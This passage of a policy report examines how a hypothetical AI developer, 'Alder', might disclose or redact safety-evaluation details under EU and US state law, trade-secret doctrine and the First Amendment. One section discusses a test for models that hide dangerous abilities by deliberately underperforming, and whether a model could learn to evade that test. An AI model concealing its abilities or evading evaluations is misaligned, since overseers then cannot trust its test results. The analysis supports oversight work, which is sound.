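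| Alder expects its next model to cross the biological threshold within a year. | Regulator | When Alder announces that model | Health agencies can prepare, while competitors do not learn the schedule early. |

Material goes to the regulator first if officials might have to act on it, and to the auditor first if somebody needs to check it but every extra copy raises the risk of a leak. An official who doubts the auditor's judgment could still read the biology tasks at Alder's offices.

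The decision about the forecast in the last row is the most doubtful, because people outside government also have an interest in knowing that a more dangerous model may be a year away. Alder could publish the forecast in March without the model's name or training dates. The sample size in the fifth row might give a patient attacker some idea of the odds of detection, but Alder relies on its filter to stop individual attackers.

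Delayed release works only if Alder sets the date or the triggering event in advance. Otherwise, a promise to publish "after the repair" can delay release indefinitely, since Alder decides when the repair is finished. The plan could let the auditor certify the repair and require Alder to publish a general description of the flaw after 90 days, even if the repair is unfinished.

Readers should also be able to see when material has been withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who cannot yet release material should register the restriction and the reason for it now, then release the material once the risk falls or safeguards exist. Without revealing its biology tasks, Alder's public plan could state in three sentences that the tasks contain hazardous information, that a named evaluator has read them, and that Alder will reconsider the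 restriction every year.

A company that keeps its evidence secret should also be limited in what it may claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who publish their evidence could rely on it fully. Those who show it only to a confidential panel or approved auditors could make strong but qualified claims. Those who show it to nobody could still describe their experience, but not use it to support a claim such as "below threshold". Reviewers could challenge the choice of category, because researchers might otherwise exaggerate the sensitivity of their material to avoid the work of releasing it.

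The same rule would suit Alder. If it refused to let even an auditor see the biology tasks, it could report that it had run a biology test, but it should not say that Alder 3 had passed.

### Europe's rule on public summaries

In Alder's table, every line is public unless there is a reason to withhold it. The European Commission's code of practice has the opposite default. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may protect sensitive commercial information and remove anything that would undermine their safeguards.

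A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. Alder could probably satisfy this by writing that it had tested Alder 3 for help with biological weapons, found the risk acceptable and added filters. It would not have to include any of the eight lines in the table. If the model counted as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, Alder would not have to publish a summary of its report. It could also skip the summary of its framework if all its models met that test.

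Whether Alder must publish a summary depends largely on the word "necessary", which the company interprets first. Alder could argue that the public does not need a summary to assess the risk because the AI Office already has the full text. A critic could answer, more convincingly, that the AI Office has few specialists, that outside scientists often find errors officials miss, and that signatories are supposed to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. The measure sets no deadline for publication and does not specify who would settle the dispute.

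Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires these developers to disclose little to the public, so the code's drafters could encourage more openness but not require it. California's law gives the public more information than the code does, but gives officials less.

A company that sells its models in both the EU and California will publish the documents California requires, and Europeans can read them. The difference between EU and state disclosure rules matters most for models that fall between the two computing thresholds. If Alder trained a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, EU law would presume that it posed systemic risk, but the three state laws would not treat it as a frontier model, so the public might see only what Alder judged necessary to publish.

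The Commission could narrow the gap without changing the Act, because signatories must interpret the code in line with guidance from the AI Office. The office could state in that guidance that thresholds, pass marks and sample sizes are always necessary to assess risk, and that a company must publish them by the day it releases the model.

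## Claiming trade secrecy

Even if a law makes Alder publish its pass marks and sample sizes, Alder can black out other lines by calling them trade secrets. Alder decides this itself, and none of the three state laws requires anyone to approve the decision before publication. The legal test for a trade secret is broad, but it does limit how much of a plan could honestly qualify.

### The legal test

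The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, breaks the federal definition into three parts:

- People who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

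A trade secret can concern almost any subject. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including plans, methods and procedures. Most states have adopted a version of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model statute with a similar definition.

According to the official comments on that statute, information stops being a trade secret once the main companies that could profit from it know it, even if the public doesn't. A company doesn't need to take extreme precautions, and it may be enough to tell employees what is secret and limit access to those who need it. The comments also allow controlled disclosure, so Alder could probably show a method to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing its claim.

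The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has much the same three requirements. Whether information is secret depends on what is known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, and the directive can protect an unusual combination of well-known parts. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, exclude trivial information.

Neither system gives the owner an exclusive right. A rival that works out Alder's method independently, or by studying a product it obtained lawfully, has generally done nothing wrong. Calling information a trade secret also does not excuse a company from disclosure laws. The European Parliament and Council's directive does not affect rules that require companies to reveal information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities. Alder can withhold a line from a legally required document only if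 a redaction clause permits it.

### Applying the test to Alder's plan

Alder's basic test method probably wouldn't qualify as a trade secret, because other developers and evaluators already know how to compare people who have a model with people who have a search engine. A cheaper way of writing realistic tasks might qualify. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a developer invents a very efficient test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer might then lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers would have no way to judge it.

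Alder has a weak claim to trade secrecy for the 15-point threshold. The number would not help a rival build or sell a better model, and if Alder has already published it, it is not a secret. Alder might argue that the threshold hints at the abilities it expects its models to have, and Hattingh notes that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a capability can be a trade secret. That argument could protect a forecast about Alder's next model, but it is a poor reason to hide a threshold that applies whatever the model scores.

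Elicitation techniques are the strongest candidates for trade secrecy. Extra training that raises Alder 3's score on simulated intrusions may also make it better at ordinary programming, which customers pay for. But Alder can protect only what its competitors don't know, so it can't claim secrecy for well-known techniques such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer.

Publishing exact computing budgets might let a competitor estimate Alder's costs or the efficiency of its systems. Readers need only a rough figure to judge how hard the testers tried, so Alder could publish a range instead, such as "between $50 and $100 per attempt".

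A failed approach can also qualify as a trade secret. The uniform act's comments give the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. If Alder spent four months on a method for detecting hidden abilities and found it unreliable, a rival that learned this could save that time. The rival might also avoid relying on a bad safety test, which gives the public a good reason to want this secret disclosed.

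Alder's claim to a failed approach would be weaker in New York, which has not adopted the uniform act. The state's courts still draw on an older definition that required a company to use the secret continuously in its business, and an abandoned method can hardly meet that requirement. None of the three state AI laws defines "trade secret", so Alder would probably rely on the broader federal definition.

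### The case for protection

Suppose Alder spends $5 million working out how to build good intrusion tasks. A competitor reads the method in Alder's report and builds an equally good set for $500,000. Alder has paid for both companies' progress, and next time it may wait for someone else to go first. The directive's recitals make the same argument about innovation in general, that companies invest less if others can take the returns from being first. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI made a similar claim about data, telling a federal court that developers spend significant time and money finding good training data and that a California disclosure law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection.

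The argument for trade secrecy is weaker for safety tests than for most inventions, because the public benefits when a rival copies a good test. It is strongest for techniques that also improve a product. Developers could recover some of the cost of developing their methods by exchanging them, much as Kolt and colleagues proposed.

Protection also affects what people write down, because engineers who expect competitors to read their notes will write less. Alder's notes about a failed test or its doubts about a grader are among the most useful things an auditor could see. If the law made them public, Alder might discuss such matters only in meetings, and then even the regulator would have no record of them. This is a good reason to keep working notes confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide a pass mark, which Alder has to write down anyway so that its testers can apply it.

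### Redacting a passage under SB 53

Suppose Alder's report on Alder 3 contains this passage: "Before the intrusion test, we trained the model for six more days on 4,000 practice tasks, which we generated by having two models set problems for each other. Its score rose from 7 to 12 out of 100." Alder wants to hide how it generated the tasks. Under the redaction clause in California's SB 53, it would proceed as follows.

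1. **Find a permitted reason.** Alder may redact to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Embarrassment is not a permitted reason.
2. **Remove only what is necessary.** Deleting the words after "generated by" protects the method. Alder has no evident need to delete the six days, the number of tasks or the scores. The law does not define "necessary", but this is the natural reading.
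3. **Explain the gap.** The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.
4. **Keep the original.** Alder must retain the redacted information for five years. The law does not specify when the period starts. If it starts when Alder publishes the report in June 2028, Alder could delete the original in June 2033, even if customers were still using the model.

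An unnecessary redaction arguably makes the report noncompliant, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty. But the attorney general would normally see only the same redacted report as everyone else, with a note about the redaction.

The clause applies only to documents that the law requires. If Alder voluntarily publishes its March plan, it can leave out whatever it likes without noting the omissions, unless it has promised more in its framework.

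### New York, Illinois and Anthropic's proposal

New York and Illinois adopted California's clause almost word for word. Anthropic had suggested a looser one in its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline for a law that would require frameworks and system cards.

| | What a company may redact as commercially sensitive | What it must explain | What it must keep | Who checks the original |
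|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | What is necessary to protect its trade secrets | The character and justification of each redaction, as far as secrecy allows | The redacted text, for five years | Nobody routinely |
| New York | Same | Same | Same | Nobody routinely |
| Illinois | Same | Same | Same; the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years | A private auditor, yearly from 2028 |
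| Anthropic's proposal | Trade secrets and "confidential business information" | Any redaction or omission, briefly | Frameworks, for at least five years | Nobody specified |

The main difference between Anthropic's proposal and the state laws is the term "confidential business information", which Anthropic did not define. A company could use it to withhold a release schedule or a contract that might not qualify as a trade secret. The proposal also would not require redactions to be necessary, and it would give companies 30 days to correct a violation. It is stricter than the state laws in one way, because companies would have to identify and justify omissions as well as redactions.

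New York's AI office could try to use its rulemaking power under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, to specify what a redaction note must contain. California's emergency office has no such general rulemaking power, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT already advises developers to set up procedures for documenting "justifiable redactions".

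In Illinois, the auditor who reads the unredacted originals could also check whether the redactions are necessary. The Illinois General Assembly told auditors to check compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, which includes the redaction clause. An auditor who found an unnecessary redaction should therefore report it.

In return, the company can forbid auditors to take notes or make copies, and require them to do all their reading on its premises. According to the Daily Herald, amendments to protect proprietary information in audits responded to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. An auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare this year's redactions with last year's. Hattingh, writing about earlier drafts, also doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous claims.

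### An informative note and an empty one

Here is a note that Alder could attach to its missing words:

> We removed eight words from section 4.2 that describe how we generated practice tasks for extra training before the intrusion test. We claim them as a trade secret because the method took seven people five months to develop and a competitor could use it to train better programming models. Fourteen employees know the method. We report in full the amount of extra training and the scores before and after it. Our outside evaluator has read the removed words.

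Another company might write:

> Certain information in this report has been redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

A reader can't tell from the second note what is missing, how much is missing or which reason applies to which gap. The company or its competitors could attach the same sentence to any of their reports. Perhaps the only claim in it that could turn out to be false is that there was a reason for the gaps.

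The first note makes several claims that an auditor or a former employee could dispute if, for example, Alder had described the method in a conference talk or 400 employees knew it. The scores are still there, so readers can also see that the redaction does not affect the result. A competitor could learn from the note that Alder has a valuable way of generating tasks, but that would be of little use.

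Sometimes even describing a redaction would reveal the secret, and the state laws allow for this. Alder should then at least mark the redaction's location and length. A company that says it cannot describe any of its 30 redactions deserves more suspicion than one that says so about a single redaction.

### Records held by the US government

A company that gives a document to a government agency also worries that someone will request it under a public-records law. Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" obtained from someone outside the government. Information can be confidential without being a trade secret, so this exemption covers more than the state redaction clauses do.

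The leading case on what "confidential" means is the US Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps every year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". After a two-day trial, a judge found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them.

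The US Supreme Court reversed that decision because the exemption does not mention competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

Suppose a federal agency promises Alder confidentiality and receives its March plan. If Alder has never published its 15-point mark, the agency could argue that the mark is confidential, even though competitors would gain almost nothing from it. This argument has some limit because Congress amended FOIA in 2016, after the newspaper had made its request. To withhold information, an agency must now reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about whether the loss of privacy is enough harm. An agency that wants to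 be able to release pass marks later should say so before it accepts a plan, and should promise confidentiality only for the rest of the plan.

Exemption 4 of FOIA also protects confidential business information, one of the grounds on which the White House withheld the names of its trusted partners in October 2026.

### Records held by the states

State governments have their own public records laws and are not subject to FOIA. The AI laws exempt some kinds of documents completely, whether or not they contain a trade secret.

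| Document in the state's hands | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Report from an employee responsible for managing risk | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Unredacted audit report, and the auditor's notes and working papers | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |

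These exemptions are less precise than the redaction clauses. Alder must explain why it removed eight words from a public report, but California can refuse to release a whole assessment of internal use without identifying anything sensitive in it. The California Legislature justified this by finding that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and it did not rely on trade secrets.

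Officials may still share some of these documents within government. California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they pass on an incident report. New York's office may consider those risks "at its discretion". If the office sends an incident report to another government body, the report remains exempt from the state's records law.

If New York's office begins to require companies to send it their frameworks, no special exemption would protect the full versions from disclosure. Alder would have to rely on the state's general exemption, which covers trade secrets and business information whose release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. The second part resembles the harm test that the Supreme Court rejected for federal records. Alder would have difficulty showing that publishing its 15-point mark would cause substantial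 injury.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Developers cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold text from the EU's AI Office, which receives frameworks and Model Reports in full. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act must protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55, which sets the duties for developers of the most capable models, applies the same protection to what they submit.

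This arrangement avoids much of the problem with redactions because the regulator can read the secret information and judge the test for itself. It doesn't help outside scientists, who may see only a short summary.

The duty to delete could also make it harder to check an old promise. If the AI Office deleted Alder's March plan after reviewing the model, officials who later suspected that Alder had changed the plan would have to ask Alder for a copy. A cryptographic hash of the original on a public register would let them confirm that the copy was genuine, without the register having to hold any of the secret text.

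### How often companies claim too much

Companies usually lose little by claiming trade secrecy too broadly. Hattingh points out that trade-secret status is often confirmed only in court, so until then a company has an incentive to treat anything that might be a trade secret as one. Even a weak claim is useful to a company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.

Withholding a small share of items can leave most disclosures incomplete, as happened with the chemicals used in fracking in the US. Oil and gas companies post the ingredients for each well on a website called FracFocus and decide for themselves which to withhold. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an analysis of more than 38,000 disclosures from 2011 to early 2013. Companies had withheld only 11% of ingredient entries as confidential, but more than 70% of disclosures were missing at least one ingredient.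 This roughly matches the 80% chance (1 − 0.89^14) that a typical disclosure, with 14 ingredients, would be missing at least one if each were withheld independently with a probability of 11%.

Some of those claims were surely valid, so the figures don't show how often companies overclaim. Challenged claims are better evidence. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of the notices companies sent to the EPA about new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 confidentiality claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The EPA had picked claims that already looked doubtful, so most of the others may have been sound. But companies had evidently made some claims they were not prepared to defend, and the EPA had enough staff to test very few claims.

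xAI has already had trouble defending such a claim in court. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data on at least 12 topics, such as the data's sources and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI sued, arguing in part that the law would destroy its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticized xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

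PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI called differences between companies' datasets commercially important, but did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. This was not enough because courts in that part of the country require a company to describe a secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may still succeed with better evidence.

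The ruling is preliminary and concerns a different law, but it is a useful guide to redaction notes. Alder's note about its practice tasks contains the kind of detail that xAI left out. As the plaintiff, xAI had to persuade a judge, whereas the state redaction clauses let Alder black out the text first, and its claim stands unless the attorney general contests it.

### Leaving things out without redacting them

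Trade-secret redactions in published frameworks and transparency reports show only part of what developers withhold, because the state laws mostly require descriptions and summaries. Alder could write, "We used additional training to draw out the model's abilities", and never mention the practice tasks. It would then have nothing to redact and no redaction note to write. xAI did something similar under the training-data law. The day after it sued, it published what it called a high-level disclosure that did not reveal its trade secrets.

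A careful company can therefore look worse than an evasive one. If Alder publishes a detailed report with four redactions, each explained, journalists can count four gaps, but they can count none in a competitor's two vague pages. None of the three laws requires a state office to collect redactions or the reasons for them, so anyone comparing companies has to read their documents one by one.

A fixed list of contents would make omissions visible. Alder could take the 28 reporting criteria that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests and mark each one in its report as "given", "redacted" or "not done". A reader could then see whether Alder had withheld a sample size as a trade secret or had never chosen one.

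## When the public interest overrides a trade secret

Alder could obey every redaction rule and still hide what readers most need to know. Suppose it invents a test for dangerous skills that a model conceals by deliberately doing badly on other tests. Alder 3 passes, and Alder publishes the result but blacks out how the test works, as in Hattingh's hypothetical case of a test that rivals could easily copy. All three state laws allow this if the method qualifies as a trade secret, even if nobody outside the company can judge the result.

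Hattingh raised this problem in September 2025, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. Catching false claims of secrecy would not solve it, because Alder's claim is true. Hattingh objects that legislators decided every conflict between a company's secret and the public's safety in the company's favor before anyone knew what the secret or the danger would be.

### Hattingh's two proposals

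Hattingh would add an exception to the redaction clause. A developer could not withhold information as a trade secret if the public needs it in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks, or about how the developer assesses and manages them. The developer could still redact the same information for another permitted reason, such as public safety. Legislators could also settle some cases in advance. They might exempt model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from disclosure in every case, and always require developers to describe a test in enough detail for readers to judge whether the test is adequate.

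The developer would apply the exception first. Alder would have to give up a secret only if it concluded that the public needed the information, that it had no other way to convey it, and that no other ground for redaction applied. Few companies would reach that conclusion about their own secrets without some outside pressure, so Hattingh also proposes a review:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the state attorney general and explains each one.
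2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard. Legislators could make this check compulsory or optional.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

An independent agency could do the job instead, and legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Hattingh considers the exception more important than the review, because with it companies would also know not to count on permanent secrecy. But Hattingh concedes that without a review, the exception might hardly change what companies redact.

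None of the three states adopted either idea. The trade-secret clause in California's SB 53, which the other two states copied, has no exception for catastrophic risk and no procedure for reviewing a claim. An Illinois auditor can report an unnecessary redaction but can't make Alder publish a genuine secret.

### One redaction, argued both ways

Suppose Alder removes from its report 14 words that explain the idea behind its test for hidden abilities. Readers can still see that Alder trained 50 models to conceal an ability, that the test caught 46 of them, and that it found nothing in Alder 3. Alder spent two years on the idea, and a competent rival could rebuild the test within a week of reading those words. No other test in the report looks for hidden abilities. Under Hattingh's exception, Alder must publish the 14 words if the public cannot be reasonably informed without them.

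Alder would argue that readers already have what they need because they know the result and the 92% success rate. Patients can likewise rely on a blood test without understanding its chemistry. If competitors can copy the test at once, Alder may spend its next two years on something else, and the public will have fewer good tests.

A critic would answer that the 92% covers only models that Alder prepared itself. Alder's training may have left a trace in all 50, and the test may be detecting that. A model that learned on its own to hide an ability might lack the trace and pass. Specialists can't assess this possibility unless they know what the test looks for. Wrongly passing a model would also undermine the rest of the report, because a low score on any other dangerous ability means little if the model was hiding what it could do.

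The critic has the better case against the report as it stands. But publishing the 14 words may not be the only way to answer the doubt. An outside evaluator could prepare 60 models by its own methods, give 30 of them a hidden ability, and not tell Alder which ones. Suppose the test catches 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags one of the others. The 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate would run from about 74% to 97%, so readers would learn that the test might miss about a quarter of such models. The trial could not fully resolve the doubt, because the evaluator's hidden abilities would also be artificial.

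The attorney general should therefore allow the redaction if Alder publishes the outside trial, explains in general terms how the evaluator prepared the models, and lists the kinds of hidden ability that the test has never been tried on. If Alder refuses the trial or can't complete it within 60 days, it should publish the 14 words. Alder would lose a valuable secret, but keeping it would mean asking the public to accept a central safety claim that no independent person had tested.

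Alder could also withdraw its trade-secret claim and redact the same words to protect public safety, arguing that a model that had read about the test might learn to evade it. Alder might be right about that risk, but Hattingh's exception would not apply, because it limits only trade-secret redactions. The attorney general would need the power to review redactions made on any ground, or companies could avoid the exception by giving a different reason for the redaction.

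### How other fields handle the conflict

Several laws already limit trade secrecy where health or safety is at stake. Hattingh cites rules in California and Pennsylvania and a proposed federal law on AI liability. Judges Koh and Bea reviewed other such laws in their 2025 opinions in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a dispute over drug prices in Oregon.

| Rule | What a trade-secret claim does not fully protect |
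|---|---|
| US pesticide law, since 1978 | Health, safety and environmental data, though manufacturing and quality-control processes stay secret |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | Most health and safety studies, and information that people need for protection against an "unreasonable risk" of injury |
| California's Public Resources Code | Certain health and safety data |
| Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks | Information that bears on public health, safety, welfare or the environment |
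| Proposed federal law on AI liability | Anything related to the product's safety, if the developer wants the law's protection from lawsuits |
| Oregon's drug-price law | Anything that the public interest requires the state to publish |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Documents held by EU institutions, if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure" |

The pesticide law lists the kinds of information that can be disclosed, so a manufacturer can tell beforehand what it may have to reveal. A similar rule for AI could make test results, sample sizes and pass marks public while protecting the training methods that improve a product. Such a rule would not settle the case of Alder's 14 words, which describe both a safety test and a valuable process. A rule that asks officials to weigh the public interest can deal with such cases, but only if officials are willing to use it.

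Since 2018, Oregon has required drug manufacturers to report to a state agency on drugs that cost at least $100 a month and rose in price by 10% or more in a year. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 secrecy claims in 1,112 reports, and by December 2023 the total had passed 10,500. The agency had not published any item that a company claimed as secret. When a judge asked whether a pending lawsuit had influenced this record, the state's lawyer said it was "possible". The state had also never defined when the public interest would require disclosure, so officials had no standard for using the exception.

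EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to request documents from EU institutions, including those filed by companies. The institution must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a report on a clinical trial. The agency had already removed some passages, but the company wanted the whole report treated as confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for the agency because the company had not shown specifically how releasing the rest would harm it, so the outcome did not depend on the public-interest exception.

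A scientist could use the same regulation to ask the AI Office for Alder's Model Report. If judges followed the *PTC* approach, Alder would have to explain how disclosing particular passages would cause harm, and it would have trouble doing so for a 15-point pass mark. The Commission might reply that the AI Act's confidentiality rules justify withholding the whole report. EU courts have let it presume that some kinds of files, such as those from merger reviews, are confidential in full. If they allowed that presumption here, the scientist would have to rebut it or show an overriding public interest, which is hard for someone who has not read the report.

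### When publishing a secret takes property

A US state that published Alder's 14 words might have to pay for them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Trade secrets can count as property, and publishing one may destroy its value. Judges generally weigh how much value the owner lost, what kind of action the government took, and whether that action upset expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing.

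The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had to give the EPA data about its pesticides before it could sell them. Congress changed the secrecy rules twice while the company was filing data, and the justices reached different answers depending on when the data was filed. The table follows Koh's account of the case.

| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law provided at the time | Could publication be a taking? |
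|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No, because nobody had promised secrecy |
| From 1972 to 1978 | The EPA could not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes, because the government would be breaking an explicit promise |
| After 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data even if they were trade secrets | No, because Monsanto knew the terms when it filed |

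Much therefore depends on what the government has promised by the time a company hands over its information, though companies have sometimes won without an explicit promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce risks to public health. According to Hattingh, the judges found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

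PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, relied on the same constitutional protection when it argued that Oregon would take property every time it used its public-interest exception. A trial judge agreed in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the ruling in August 2025. Koh, writing for the majority, reasoned that drug companies should expect disclosure rules because their industry is heavily regulated. Oregon's trade-secret law had also contained a public-interest exception since 1987. A manufacturer that valued its secrets more than its Oregon sales could stop selling there, much as Monsanto could have sold its pesticides only abroad.

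The last argument is the weakest. In 2015 the US Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that growers received in exchange for giving the government 47% of their crop. Koh answered that physically taking raisins is different from requiring disclosure, and that the Court had distinguished the raisin case from one about hazardous products. Still, few AI companies could realistically leave the California market, so a judge might find that they, like the growers, have no real choice.

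PhRMA also made its case harder to win by attacking the whole exception before Oregon had used it. It had to show that every possible use would be unconstitutional, and Koh could imagine constitutional ones, such as publishing only part of a collection of data and leaving most of its value intact. A company whose secret Oregon published could still sue over that disclosure, so PhRMA (2026) overstates the ruling when it says, in its petition to the US Supreme Court, that drug manufacturers can never bring such claims.

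The petition asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no protected expectations in their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). A ruling for PhRMA could make any public-interest exception for AI much more expensive to use.

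### Why early promises may bind later legislators

California could not defend an AI exception quite as Oregon defended its own, because governments have regulated drugs and pesticides for generations, while the first state law on frontier AI dates from 2025. California would have to rely more on having warned companies in advance, which the Oregon case suggests could be enough. Bea, who dissented from the rest of the decision, agreed that the property claim failed, citing Oregon's long-standing exception.

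Hattingh fears that AI laws without a public-interest exception are leading companies to expect protection for their trade secrets whatever the risk to the public. If legislators protect every trade secret for ten years, even where lives are at stake, a company may persuade a court that it reasonably expected that protection to continue.

*Monsanto* limits the danger. Once Congress withdrew its 1972 promise of secrecy in 1978, it could let the EPA publish data that companies filed afterward. A state could change its AI law in the same way, but the old promise would still cause problems in two situations.

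California already holds some documents in confidence, such as the summaries of risk from internal use that developers submit. Suppose a developer called Alder files a summary in 2028, and in 2030, after an accident, a new legislature wants to publish all the old summaries. Alder's position would closely resemble Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. California could publish a general account of the risks, but it might owe Alder compensation if it revealed a trade secret from the summary.

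The other concerns methods that a company developed under the old rule but first has to describe under a new one. Suppose Alder invents its test for hidden abilities in 2027, and a 2029 law requires developers to explain such tests. In *Monsanto*, the justices looked at the law in force when the company filed its data, which would favor the state. But Koh also quoted an opinion that an owner's expectations depend partly on the rules in force when it acquires the property. Alder acquired its method in 2027, when California expressly allowed it to redact trade secrets. A court could reasonably decide either way, and companies develop more such methods every year.

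A state that isn't ready to adopt a full exception could still preserve its freedom to act later by adding one sentence to a statute now. The sentence would say that permission to redact creates no lasting right to secrecy, and that later laws may require disclosure where catastrophic risk is involved. This would not make up for a badly designed exception, but it would give companies notice that the rules could change.

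### The right not to speak

Companies also argue that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Judges apply different tests depending on the kind of speech. Under strict scrutiny, a law is presumed invalid unless the state shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For commercial speech, such as advertising, the state usually needs only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and its aim. Requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech can face an even easier test.

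The judges in the Oregon case disagreed about whether explanations of price increases are commercial speech. The majority held that they are, because they concern the economics of particular products on the market, and upheld the law. Bea would have allowed Oregon to demand facts such as a drug's price, its sales and how long it had been on the market. But he thought that making a company explain why it raised a price went far beyond an ordinary sale. He wrote that nobody who buys a Ford pickup expects the dealer to reveal management's forecasts of taxes and competitors' prices.

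xAI had no stake in drug prices, but it asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case because it expects states to use the same reasoning against AI companies. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns that states could make Rolex explain how it chooses its customers, or make Coca-Cola reveal its formula. It argues that a company's right to stay silent can matter as much as its right to speak, since talking about its training data would hand its advantage to rivals. In a footnote, it accepts that health and safety warnings may get more lenient treatment because they have a long history.

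Alder's pass mark, sample size and test score look like facts that even Bea would let a state demand. Its written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable looks more like a manufacturer's justification of its prices. A state that wants to avoid a long fight should therefore demand the figures first.

The Oregon ruling may also help AI regulators less than it seems to. The majority stressed that the drugs were available for purchase, which is not true of a model that Alder uses only inside the company. Oregon also benefited from posting the information on its own website, so that companies do not have to deliver the message themselves. California requires developers to publish on their own websites. Under Hattingh's review, the attorney general could post the disputed passage, which would bring the arrangement closer to the one the Ninth Circuit upheld.

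### xAI's case against California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarize their training data, is a more direct test of these arguments than SB 53. AB 2013 has exemptions for matters such as national security and aircraft operation but none for trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

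In March 2026, the trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had described its own data too vaguely, so the ruling left the larger constitutional questions open. PPC Land reports that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny xAI wanted. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, but a company needs to show more than that to suspend a law before trial.

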